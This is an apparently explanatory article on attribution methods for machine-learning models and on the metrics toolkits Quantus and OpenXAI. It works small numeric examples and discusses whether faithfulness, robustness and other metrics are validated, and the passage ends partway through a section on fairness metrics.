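# Toolkits for benchmarking feature attributions (Quantus, OpenXAI and synthetic benchmarks) and whether their metrics have been validated

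## What feature attributions are and why they are hard to check

A feature attribution explains one of a machine-learning model's predictions by giving each input feature a number for how much it mattered to that prediction. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the entries on a loan application. A procedure that produces these numbers is called an attribution method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where an attribution lets the doctor see which part of the image led to the result. US law requires creditors to tell rejected loan applicants the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to write the notices that give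 these reasons with algorithmic explanation methods.

For such uses an attribution needs faithfulness, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does. A faithful attribution need not look sensible. If a model rejected an applicant because of their postcode, a faithful attribution ranks the postcode highest, even if the bank would prefer to see income there. Software toolkits such as Quantus and OpenXAI are designed to measure faithfulness and related qualities with formulas called metrics. Researchers have not settled whether those metrics can be trusted.

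### Six common methods

The simplest method, Gradient, takes the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output changes when that feature changes a little. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. The paper starts from a linear score, where the size of each weight shows the importance of its pixel, and then treats the network as roughly linear near the given image. Gradient x Input multiplies each slope by the feature's own value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

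Both methods use the slope at a single point, which can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so Gradient gives x no importance, even though only x could have raised the output. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline value (one that stands in for an absent feature, such as zero or a black pixel) to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance covered. In this example the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, equal to the full rise in the output. In general, the scores from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline,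 a property called completeness.

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes the gradient for each and averages the results. LIME runs the model on many altered versions of the input, fits a linear model to the outputs with more weight on the versions closest to the original, and uses the fitted coefficients as the attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It compares the output with and without a feature, for every combination of the other features, and takes a weighted average of the differences. With one particular weighting and no regularisation, LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values. This version is called Kernel SHAP, and *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) uses it.

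Most of these methods are about a decade old and are still the standard comparison. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) proposes a new method for tabular data and compares it with Gradient x Input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. The comparison uses 50 steps along the path for Integrated Gradients, 200 background samples for SHAP and 1,000 altered neighbours for LIME. Researchers have to choose these settings, and the attribution can change with them.

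### An example with three features

Suppose a linear model computes the score s = 2a + 1b − 0.5c. The input is (a, b, c) = (0.5, 4, 1), and the baseline is zero for every feature. The score is 1 + 4 − 0.5 = 4.5.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Gradient x Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| c | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Gradient and Gradient x Input rank the features differently, and neither ranking is wrong. Gradient puts a first because one more unit of a would add 2 to the score, twice what one more unit of b would add. Gradient x Input puts b first because b's value is large, so b already accounts for 4 of the 4.5 points.

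*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an investment example. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone with new money to invest should compare the multipliers and choose the second. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final sum and the second only $10,000. The paper calls attributions "local" if they describe the effect of small changes around the input, and "global" if they describe a feature's contribution relative to a baseline.

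The other methods match one of the two lists. A linear score has the same slopes everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns the same numbers as Gradient, at least on average. Integrated Gradients returns the same numbers as Gradient x Input, and so does SHAP if absent features are replaced with zero. LIME can match either list. A regression on the features' values recovers (2, 1, −0.5), while a regression on whether each feature is present or absent recovers (1, 4, −0.5). The choice of baseline also affects the result. If the baseline for b were 4 instead of zero, Integrated Gradients would give b an attribution of zero. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline.

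### Why a neural network has no answer key

Anyone can check the attributions above by reading the weights. A ground-truth explanation is an attribution that people can take as correct because they know how the data or the model was made. An ordinary trained network doesn't come with one. Its slopes differ from one input to the next, and the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

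Even full knowledge of the function does not always determine which attribution is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number and so determines the output. The Shapley calculation attributes half to each feature, because neither can raise the output alone. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right. Ancona and colleagues proved a more general limit for Gradient x Input, Integrated Gradients and three related methods. Ideally, the attributions for any group of features would add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. A single number per feature cannot record how features interact, so none of the five methods achieves this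 for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same attributions.

A more practical obstacle is that an odd-looking attribution may be faithful to the model. If an attribution for a photograph of a butterfly highlights the leaf underneath, the method may be wrong, or the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies. Sundararajan and colleagues had such a picture, and reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated faults in the method from faults in the model or side effects of altering the data. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any decent method ought to have. The axioms rule out some methods, but by their own account Shapley values satisfy the same axioms as Integrated Gradients, so the axioms don't determine which of the two answers for min(x₁, x₂) is right.

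Looking at the heatmaps doesn't help much either. Ancona and colleagues argue that people tend to favour explanations that match their expectations, and so may mark down a method that is closer to what the network does. They compared heatmaps of a handwritten zero from two methods, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1, which blanks out one pixel at a time. The Integrated Gradients map was less scattered and highlighted the empty middle of the digit, which looks like a sensible clue. When they removed pixels in the order each method ranked them, the Occlusion-1 pixels changed the output more for about the first 20 removals, and the Integrated Gradients pixels changed it more after that.

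### Metrics as substitutes for the answer

The pixel-removal test is an early example of a metric, a formula that scores the quality of an attribution. Nobody has the correct attribution to compare against, so the test checks something that should follow from a correct one. If the top pixels matter, removing them should lower the output. Another early test used boxes that people had drawn around the object in each photograph and measured how much of the attribution fell inside. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted both tests. The altered images may be unlike any the network was trained on, which alone could make the output drop. The box test lowers a method's score for highlighting something outside the box, such as the leaf, even when the network uses it.

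In the three-feature example, which attribution method does better depends on what the metric assumes. Setting b to zero lowers the score from 4.5 to 0.5, while setting a to zero lowers it only to 3.5, so Gradient x Input does better on a metric that removes the top feature. Raising each feature by 0.1 instead changes the score by 0.2 for a and 0.1 for b, so Gradient does better on a metric based on small changes.

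In measurement theory, a metric is reliable if it gives consistent results under the same conditions, and valid if it measures the property it is named after. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms three times in a row is reliable, but it would not be valid if a shop sold it as a fitness meter, because it would still measure weight. A useful metric must be both reliable and valid. Shanklin and colleagues apply this distinction to faithfulness metrics, arguing that finding that a metric reliably measures some requirement does not yet establish that it specifies the requirement appropriately.

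It also helps to separate the software that produces attributions from the software that scores them. Captum belongs mainly to the first group. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, present it as a library for PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks, with many attribution methods behind one common interface. A toolkit such as Quantus or OpenXAI is for the next step, in which attributions go in and scores come out. The border is not perfectly clean, since Captum also includes two metrics. One, max-sensitivity, measures how much an attribution changes when the input moves slightly. The other, infidelity, compares the change in output that an attribution predicts for a given perturbation (a deliberate change to the input) with the change that actually follows, and averages the squared error:

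infidelity = average of (I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here φ is the attribution and I is the perturbation. On the linear example, Gradient's list (2, 1, −0.5) gets a perfect score of zero. The Gradient x Input list doesn't, because it predicts a change of 0.1 in the model's output when feature a changes by 0.1, and the actual change is 0.2. But the same list exactly predicts the change in output when a feature is set to zero. Captum therefore uses an adapted formula for attributions of that type, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced both metrics, recommends comparing attributions of each type separately.

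### How often the methods disagree in practice

This matters in practice because the methods often give different answers on real models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement between them. Twenty-four thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, but they expected the top features, their order and their signs to match. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

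The researchers then measured the disagreement between the six methods described above (with Kernel SHAP for SHAP) on four datasets. One measure was rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how similarly two methods order the features. On a neural network trained with COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants with seven features each, most of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. As in the three-feature example, Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient x Input with Integrated Gradients, but either of the first two disagreed strongly with either of the last two. On images, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had almost no correlation (0.001).

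*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, suggests that this disagreement is less alarming than it first appears. Methods that compute different quantities should not be expected to agree, whereas a method that ranks features differently from run to run with the same settings would be faulty. Differences in what the methods compute probably explain much of what Krishna and colleagues found, given how neatly the gradient methods split. This is little help to a practitioner who has two conflicting lists and wants to know which features drove a decision.

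Hardly any practitioners described a principled way to choose between explanations that conflicted. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 participants conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Common reasons for their choices were that one method had better theory behind it or was newer, that its output matched intuition better, or that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two would try a metric. The samples are small, so these proportions deserve little weight.

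Findings like these created demand for toolkits. Krishna and colleagues, whose study shares authors with OpenXAI, called for principled metrics that would let practitioners tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Many more metrics have since appeared, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that users are still unsure how to proceed, partly because the metrics can also disagree with each other.

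Researchers have responded in four ways. Some score each attribution with many metrics, so that the result doesn't depend on a single formula. Others test attributions against cases where the right answer is known. A third group wants to test the metrics before anyone relies on them, and a fourth thinks the choice of metric should depend on what the explanation is for. They disagree about whether metrics of the same property give consistent results, whether metrics give good explanations better scores than bad ones, and whether removing features distorts the scores.

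## Scoring with many metrics: how Quantus works

Quantus is a free Python library for scoring each attribution with many metrics. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) offered it as a remedy for papers that base their conclusions on "one-sided, sometimes methodologically questionable evaluation procedures". The user supplies a trained model, some inputs with their labels, and attributions for those inputs, and the library computes the metrics the user has chosen.

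### The case for using many metrics

The best argument for using many metrics is that almost any single metric gives a top score to some useless attribution. A method that returns the same numbers for every input gets a perfect score for stability because its attributions never change. A method that puts all the importance on one arbitrary feature gets the best possible score for conciseness. A method that returns new random noise each time does well on a test of whether explanations for different classes differ. Each of these methods fails at least one of the other tests, so a user who runs all three will detect the problem.

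Another argument for a shared library is that it makes omitted metrics easier to spot and lets other people rerun the same test, though it can't stop anyone from choosing favourable metrics. Stassin (2023) observed that papers proposing new methods for images often compare them on only a few of the available metrics. A researcher who picks metrics after seeing the results can make a favourite method look good. Even careful researchers who write their own code end up with different settings and preprocessing, which Hedström and colleagues blame for contradictory results in the literature.

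Supporters of this view don't claim that good scores prove an attribution correct. In Quantus' *User guidelines*, the developers warn that just "throwing" metrics at explanations is not a productive approach. They advise users to read the paper behind each metric, check how its settings affect the result, and score a random explanation alongside the real ones as a control. They also write that "a single metric never suffices as a sole criterion". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also argues against relying on one metric, because the method one faithfulness metric ranks highest often comes last on another. It recommends reporting such disagreements along with the scores. For someone who has to choose an explanation method now, a documented set of imperfect tests, used with this much care, is better than a single imperfect test or a look at the heatmaps.

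### The six categories

The developers sorted the metrics into six categories. The counts below come from the 2023 paper and the list in the current Quantus documentation.

| Category | Property | 2023 paper | Current list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | More important features affect the prediction more | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | Slight changes to the input barely change the attribution | 4 | 8 |
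| Localisation | The attribution falls within a region of interest | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | A few features carry most of the attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Randomisation | The attribution changes when the model or target class changes at random | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | The attribution has a specified mathematical property | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 37 |

The paper compared Quantus's 27 metrics with 2 in Captum, 2 in AIX360 (IBM's explanation toolkit) and 1 in TorchRay, a library for explaining image networks. The comparison slightly favours Quantus, because the other three exist mainly to produce attributions. It also left out OpenXAI. Still, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) counts Quantus among the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind. Version 0.6.0, released around July 2025, was still the latest in October 2026.

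### Faithfulness

Faithfulness Correlation measures whether the features with larger attributions cause larger drops in the output when they are absent. For one input, the calculation has four steps:

1. Pick a random subset S of the features, of a fixed size.
2. Replace those features with baseline values and record how far the output drops.
3. Add up the attributions of the same features.
4. Repeat with many subsets, and correlate the sums with the drops.

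The documentation of another explanation library, Xplique's *mu fidelity*, gives the formula, which in the notation used above is:

faithfulness correlation = corr over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x_S) )

Here x_S is the input with the features in S set to their baseline values. The correlation is normally Pearson's, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the sums and the drops lie on a rising straight line. By default, Quantus draws 100 subsets of 224 features each, which is one pixel in 224 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Users have to choose a smaller subset size for data with fewer than 224 features, such as a loan application with 20 entries.

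The three-feature model from the previous section, s = 2a + 1b − 0.5c with input (0.5, 4, 1), is small enough to work through by hand. Setting one feature at a time to zero lowers the score by 1 for a and 4 for b, and raises it by 0.5 for c, so the drops are (1, 4, −0.5). Gradient x Input gives the same three values, so its correlation with the drops is 1. Gradient gives (2, 1, −0.5). Subtracting each list's mean leaves (−0.5, 2.5, −2) for the drops and about (1.17, 0.17, −1.33) for Gradient. The products of matching entries add up to 2.5. Dividing this by the square root of each list's summed squares (3.24 and 1.78) gives a correlation of about 0.43.

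Pixel-Flipping is a version of the pixel-removal test described earlier. It replaces the feature with the highest attribution, then also the next highest, and so on, recording the output each time. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k replacements, the area under the resulting curve is:

area = Σ ½ [ f(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) + f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] for k = 1 to n

A smaller area is better. Gradient x Input removes b, then a, then c, and the score goes from 4.5 to 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which gives an area of 2.25. Gradient removes a first, and the score goes from 4.5 to 3.5, −0.5 and 0, which gives an area of 5.25.

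Most of the other faithfulness metrics are variations on these two. Region Perturbation removes patches instead of single pixels, and ROAD replaces the removed pixels with noisy estimates. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, groups several more by the same two choices. Some alter all the features at random, some zero them singly or in small groups, and some work with subsets of a fixed size. They compare the change in output with raw attributions, attributions scaled by the size of the alteration, or summed attributions. The 12 faithfulness metrics are therefore far from independent.

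### Robustness and localisation

Max-Sensitivity, which Captum also includes, adds a little random noise to the input, recomputes the attribution, and measures how far it has moved. After many repeats it keeps the largest movement:

max-sensitivity = max over δ of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ(x) ‖

Here δ is the noise, and the double bars denote the length of the list of changes. Quantus divides this by a second norm, which the user can also choose, and takes 200 noise samples by default. Lower scores are better. Because the metric keeps the maximum over the samples, scores tend to rise with the number of samples, so a score from 10 samples is not comparable with one from 200.

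On the linear model, Gradient scores zero, the best possible result, because the slopes are the same everywhere. Gradient x Input changes with the input. If the noise can shift each feature by up to 0.2, the three attributions can change by up to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a combined change with a length of about 0.46 before any division. This higher score does not make Gradient x Input a worse description of the model, since the contributions themselves have changed. The developers' definition of robustness assumes that the model's output stays about the same, and an optional setting discards cases where the prediction changes.

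Localisation metrics apply mainly to images and need an extra input, a mask that marks the relevant region. For a photograph of a dog, the mask might be the dog's outline. Relevance Mass Accuracy is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside it:

relevance mass accuracy = Σ φᵢ⁺ inside the mask / Σ φᵢ⁺ over the whole image

The plus sign means that negative attributions count as zero. If the positive attributions add up to 10 and the dog's pixels account for 7, the score is 0.7. A Quantus tutorial applies the metric to photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with attributions from Saliency (Gradient without the signs). The scores range from about 0.001 to 0.99 across images. As with the earlier box test, a low score may only mean that the model uses the background. The developers acknowledge this in their guidelines, saying that even seemingly objective metrics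 depend on what a user expects to see.

The same tutorial also shows that the number of metrics can mislead. Its second localisation metric, Attribution Localisation, gives the same scores as Relevance Mass Accuracy on every image. The documentation describes both as the same ratio, so together they provide only one piece of evidence.

### Complexity, randomisation and axioms

Complexity metrics measure whether an explanation is short enough to take in. Sparseness does this with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. With the attributions stripped of their signs and sorted from smallest (v₁) to largest (vₙ), the formula is:

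sparseness = Σ (2i − n − 1) vᵢ / (n Σ vᵢ)

The score is 0 when every feature has the same importance and approaches 1 when a single feature out of many has all the importance. Gradient x Input scores higher on the example (0.42) than Gradient (0.29) because 4 stands out more from its neighbours than 2 does. The formula uses only the attributions, so it can't establish whether only highly attributed features are "truly predictive of the model output", which is what the documentation says Sparseness measures. A method that always highlights one irrelevant pixel would get the top score.

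Random Logit checks whether an attribution depends on the class it is supposed to explain. A logit is the model's raw score for a class before conversion to a probability. The metric computes one attribution for the correct class y and another for a randomly chosen class y′, and then compares them:

random logit = similarity( φ for y, φ for y′ )

The tutorial uses structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, which runs from −1 to 1. Xplique's *Random Logit Metric* documentation explains that lower is better, because a high score suggests that the heatmap would look the same whichever class it was explaining. The Saliency method scores between 0.28 and 0.82 on the tutorial's images. It's hard to tell which of these scores are bad, because if the random class happens to be another breed of dog, much of the evidence for the two classes should overlap. This category also contains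 the parameter randomisation test, which scrambles the model's weights instead of switching the class.

Axiomatic metrics check a mathematical property directly. Completeness, the property introduced with Integrated Gradients, has this formula:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here x′ is the baseline input. Quantus returns True or False for each input. In the example, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 4.5. The Gradient x Input attributions add up to 4.5 and pass, while the Gradient attributions add up to 2.5 and fail.

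### The two attributions side by side

Five of the seven metrics apply to the three-feature example. Relevance Mass Accuracy would need a mask, and Random Logit would need a second class.

| Metric | Better score | Gradient | Gradient x Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | Higher | 0.43 | 1 |
| Pixel-Flipping (area) | Lower | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| Max-Sensitivity (before division) | Lower | 0 | 0.46 |
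| Sparseness | Higher | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Completeness | True | False | True |

The metrics have different scales, and higher scores are better for some but worse for others, even within a category, so averaging the scores across metrics would produce a meaningless number. Hedström and colleagues say that lower is generally better for complexity metrics, for example, but higher is better for Sparseness. They tell users to check each metric's documentation for such exceptions.

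Counting wins doesn't work either. Gradient x Input beats Gradient by four wins to one, but three of its wins are on Faithfulness Correlation, Pixel-Flipping and Completeness. All three metrics compare the input with a baseline of zero, which favours Gradient x Input, so these wins should count as one. More metrics help only if they make different assumptions, and a count of 37 metrics reveals little about how many different assumptions they make.

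### Running a metric and choosing its settings

A metric takes two lines of code. The first creates it with its settings, and the second applies it:

```
metric = quantus.FaithfulnessCorrelation(subset_size=224, perturb_baseline="black")
scores = metric(model=model, x_batch=images, y_batch=labels, a_batch=attributions)
```

Robustness metrics also need the function that produces the attributions, because they recompute attributions on noisy inputs. The `evaluate` function runs several metrics on several attribution methods at once. It treats each combination of settings as a separate metric, so Max-Sensitivity gets one result with 10 samples and another with 20.

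The user has to decide what replaces a removed feature, how many features to remove at a time, whether to rescale the attributions, whether to keep their signs, and which measure of similarity to use. Hedström and colleagues write that practitioners know outcomes "can be highly sensitive to the parameterisation of metrics" but that the field has not yet publicly recognised this. By default, whenever a user creates a metric, the library prints a warning that lists the settings most likely to affect the score. For Faithfulness Correlation, these are the baseline value, the subset size and the number of runs.

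The small example confirms this concern. Dropping the signs from the attributions turns Gradient's list into (2, 1, 0.5) and cuts its Faithfulness Correlation from 0.43 to 0.14, while Gradient x Input falls only from 1 to 0.98. Replacing b with 4 instead of zero reverses the order of the methods, and Gradient then scores 0.95 and Gradient x Input 0.14.

Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* trains a small image classifier to 61% accuracy and scores four attribution methods with Faithfulness Correlation under 12 combinations of settings (two baselines, three subset sizes and two kinds of correlation). Occlusion, which covers small patches of the image and measures the effect, ranked first in three combinations, second in three, third in three and last in three. GradientShap, a gradient-based version of SHAP, had the highest score in half the combinations, and Saliency had the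 lowest in two thirds.

A researcher could have reported Occlusion as the best or the worst of the four methods, even with correct code. Some of the change in ranking is probably due to sampling noise rather than the settings, because the tutorial used only 10 random subsets per image and the few scores it prints lie between 0.01 and 0.08. Such noise would also make a ranking from a single run unreliable.

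In Quantus' *Getting Started*, the developers suggest varying the settings to which a metric is most sensitive. A ranking that stays the same across these settings deserves more trust than one that depends on a single choice. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares two types of image network, attributes conflicting findings to inconsistent baselines, datasets and masking thresholds. It instead fixes all the settings within Quantus so that the remaining differences reflect the networks. This makes the comparison consistent but doesn't show that another reasonable choice of settings would have led to the same result.

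The random control that the guidelines recommend is perhaps the most useful precaution, because many scores are hard to interpret on their own. In the ImageNet tutorial, Integrated Gradients gets Faithfulness Correlations between −0.22 and 0.22, averaging about −0.02. A shuffled attribution should also average about zero. Without a control, a reader can't tell whether Integrated Gradients performs badly on these images or whether removing one pixel in 224 is too weak a test to detect anything.

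Users also need to decide what they want an attribution to be faithful to. The guidelines describe a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features. An attribution that gives all the importance to that feature is right about the model. If the model is retrained and uses the other feature instead, the attribution will change completely. The method may look unstable, even though it described each model correctly. Someone who wants to learn about the data rather than one particular model may reasonably want both features to rank highly.

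### How a 2026 study used the metrics

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates current practice. The researchers chose Quantus for its range and used five of its metrics: Faithfulness Estimate and Selectivity for faithfulness, average and maximum sensitivity for robustness, and Complexity. They applied these to LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees). Feature Ablation replaces each feature with its average and uses the change in output as the attribution.

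LIME was the most stable under small changes to the input but had low faithfulness, while Kernel SHAP was the least stable on average. Feature Ablation had by far the highest Faithfulness Estimate, averaging between 0.79 and 0.99 across models of different accuracy, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP. But it also had the largest single instability, a maximum sensitivity of 72.6. A study with one metric would have missed most of these differences, and to that extent the results support using several.

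Two of the findings probably reflect the metrics as much as the explanations. Faithfulness Estimate removes features and correlates the resulting drops with the attributions. Feature Ablation's attributions are also drops from removing features, so it has the same advantage that Gradient x Input had in the small example. Pereira and colleagues suggested that this similarity raises the correlation. The three methods scored almost the same on Selectivity, which removes features in order, as Pixel-Flipping does. Among the least accurate models, for example, they averaged 0.632, 0.634 and 0.635 on predictions that all the models got right.

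Pereira and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features in a dataset and Complexity, which uses entropy to measure how widely an attribution spreads over the features. This was the strongest such relationship in their study, and they concluded that a dataset's complexity may affect how trustworthy explanations are. But the maximum Complexity score is the natural logarithm of the number of features, which is about 1.4 for their smallest dataset, with 4 features, and about 7.5 for the largest, with 1,776. The score would therefore tend to rise with the number of features even if the explanations were equally good.

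Despite its title, the study does not test the metrics, because it includes neither a random attribution as a control nor a case with a known answer. Pereira and colleagues write that several Quantus metrics have already been "explored and validated" on images, but the tutorial they cite applied Quantus to climate data without validating the metrics. They also had to adapt Selectivity, which Quantus implements for images, by reshaping each row of a table so that the library would treat its entries as pixels. They did not check whether the metric still works after that change.

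*NObSP* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, uses metrics more cautiously. It applies Faithfulness Correlation to tables and Sparseness to both tables and images. For one type of coarse heatmap it removes whole regions, on the grounds that removing single pixels doesn't suit such maps. It notes that no metric is neutral across families of attribution methods, and promises to report several and state their biases where relevant. This is close to what the Quantus developers recommend, though it too relies on judgement about what the biases are.

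### Testing the code and testing the metrics

Hedström and colleagues describe Quantus as "thoroughly tested", which is a fair description of the software. Automated tests run on every contribution and must cover a minimum share of the code. For release 0.6.0, the developers rewrote five metrics to run faster, including Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping. According to the release notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, they compared the new outputs with the old ones over 30 random runs per sample. Metrics without randomness had to match almost exactly. For the others, statistical tests showed strong agreement in more than 90% of cases.

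Such tests check that the new code does what the old code did. They can't reveal an error that both versions share, or a formula that measures the wrong thing. The Sparseness metric could be free of bugs and still be a poor guide to whether people find an explanation easy to understand. The developers warn in their guidelines that a metric may not measure what its inventor claims, and give the example of using entropy to stand for complexity.

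The guidelines also don't establish that each formula matches the one its inventors intended, and the inventors have not verified the implementations. Many inventors never released their code, and some papers omit the settings or even the mathematical definition, so the Quantus developers had to supply the missing details. The Quantus documentation can be ambiguous too. One page for Faithfulness Correlation describes correlation with the model's output on the altered input, and another describes correlation with the change in output. Taken literally, these would give scores of opposite sign.

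Some outputs in the ImageNet tutorial, whose saved results date from late 2022, need checking. Completeness returns False on every image for Integrated Gradients, which has that property by design. The approximation of the path, a mismatched baseline or rescaled attributions could explain this. Relevance Rank Accuracy returns the same value, about 0.00004, for every image, though it should depend on how many of the top pixels fall inside the mask. Later releases may have fixed the causes. The project has corrected several metrics and changed how it rescales attributions by default, so the developers ask users to record which version they used.

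A user who follows all of this advice will know which formula and settings produced each score, but not which score to believe when two metrics disagree. In *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024*, Hedström (2024), the library's lead developer, acknowledges that using several metrics often leads to conflicting results. This problem prompted the same group to build MetaQuantus, a separate toolkit for testing the metrics.

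## Comparing attributions with model coefficients: how OpenXAI works

Quantus users supply the data, the model and most of the settings, so two studies that use it may have little else in common. OpenXAI, a toolkit for tabular data from a group based mainly at Harvard, fixes these choices in advance. Unlike Quantus, it also includes a set of models simple enough to come with explanations that are meant to be correct. Whether they are correct is open to dispute, and the dispute affects most of OpenXAI's published results.

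### The case for a fixed pipeline

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues (2022) objected that most findings about attribution methods came from small experiments, often on a single dataset. For example, a finding that gradient methods are unstable on handwritten digits may not hold for loan applications. Without shared code, other researchers could not easily check whether it did.

OpenXAI therefore supplies every part of the experiment. It has seven real datasets on lending, income, criminal justice and health, and one artificial dataset. Each comes with two trained models, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The toolkit runs the six attribution methods described earlier and a random control, and keeps the default settings in a configuration file. A user can test a new method with a few lines of code that load a dataset and a model, compute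 the attributions and score them.

This makes it harder to pick a favourable dataset or setting, and it makes results from different papers comparable. The random control is an advantage over Quantus, which only recommends one. But the results are specific to 16 small models, and any mistake in the shared settings affects every comparison that uses them.

### Six measures of agreement

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability. OpenXAI treats the coefficients as the ground-truth explanation for every prediction. It then compares each attribution with the coefficients, using six metrics that Krishna and colleagues had devised to measure disagreement between attribution methods.

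If the three-feature model from the earlier sections, s = 2a + 1b − 0.5c, is the sum inside a logistic regression, the ground truth is its coefficients, (2, 1, −0.5), which Gradient also returns. For the input (0.5, 4, 1), Gradient x Input multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value and returns the contributions, (1, 4, −0.5). The table shows how the contributions score against the coefficients. "Top k" means the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs, and here k is 2.

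| Metric | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-k lists / k | 1 |
| Rank agreement | features in both lists at the same rank / k | 0 |
| Sign agreement | features in both lists with the same sign / k | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | features in both lists with the same rank and sign / k | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order / all pairs | 0.67 |

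In the formula for rank correlation, n is the number of features and dᵢ is the gap between feature i's two ranks. The last two metrics use all the features, so they don't depend on k, but the other four depend on it heavily. With k = 1, all four are zero, because a ranks first by coefficient and b ranks first by contribution. With k = 3, feature agreement is 1 for any attribution, because every list contains all three features.

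### PGI and PGU

A neural network has no list of coefficients, so OpenXAI also has two metrics that need only the model's output. Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top k features, leaves the others alone and measures how far the predicted probability moves on average. Prediction Gap on Unimportant features (PGU) does the reverse:

PGI = average of | f(x) − f(x′) |, with noise on the top k features

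PGU = average of | f(x) − f(x′) |, with noise on all the other features

A good attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU. According to the paper's appendix, the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each score averages 100 noisy copies. The toolkit first rescales every feature to between 0 and 1, so typical noise is about a tenth of the feature's range. A yes-or-no feature can't change by a tenth, so OpenXAI flips it with a probability of 0.1 × √(2/π), or about 0.08, which gives it the same average change as a continuous feature.

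### Stability and fairness

Three metrics measure how much an attribution changes when the input barely changes. Relative Input Stability (RIS) is:

RIS = ( ‖x‖ / ‖φ(x)‖ ) · max over x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Each candidate x′ is x with noise of 0.00001 added that leaves the predicted class unchanged. The factor at the front makes the measure relative, so a method can't look stable just by returning small numbers. Relative Representation Stability (RRS) compares the change in the attribution with the change in the network's hidden layer instead of the input, and Relative Output Stability (ROS) compares it with the change in the output. In the three-feature example, Gradient has an RIS of 0 because its attribution never changes. Gradient x Input has an RIS of 2, which occurs when all the noise falls on a.

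OpenXAI reports these scores as logarithms, so a more negative value means a smaller change and a more stable explanation. In 2022, however, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that values closer to zero are better. On the German Credit dataset, they therefore marked SHAP (−0.23) as the best method for RIS, ahead of SmoothGrad (−4.78), although SmoothGrad was the more stable of the two. The tables in the March 2024 revision of the paper treat lower values as better.

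Fairness is the gap in any of these metrics between two groups of people:

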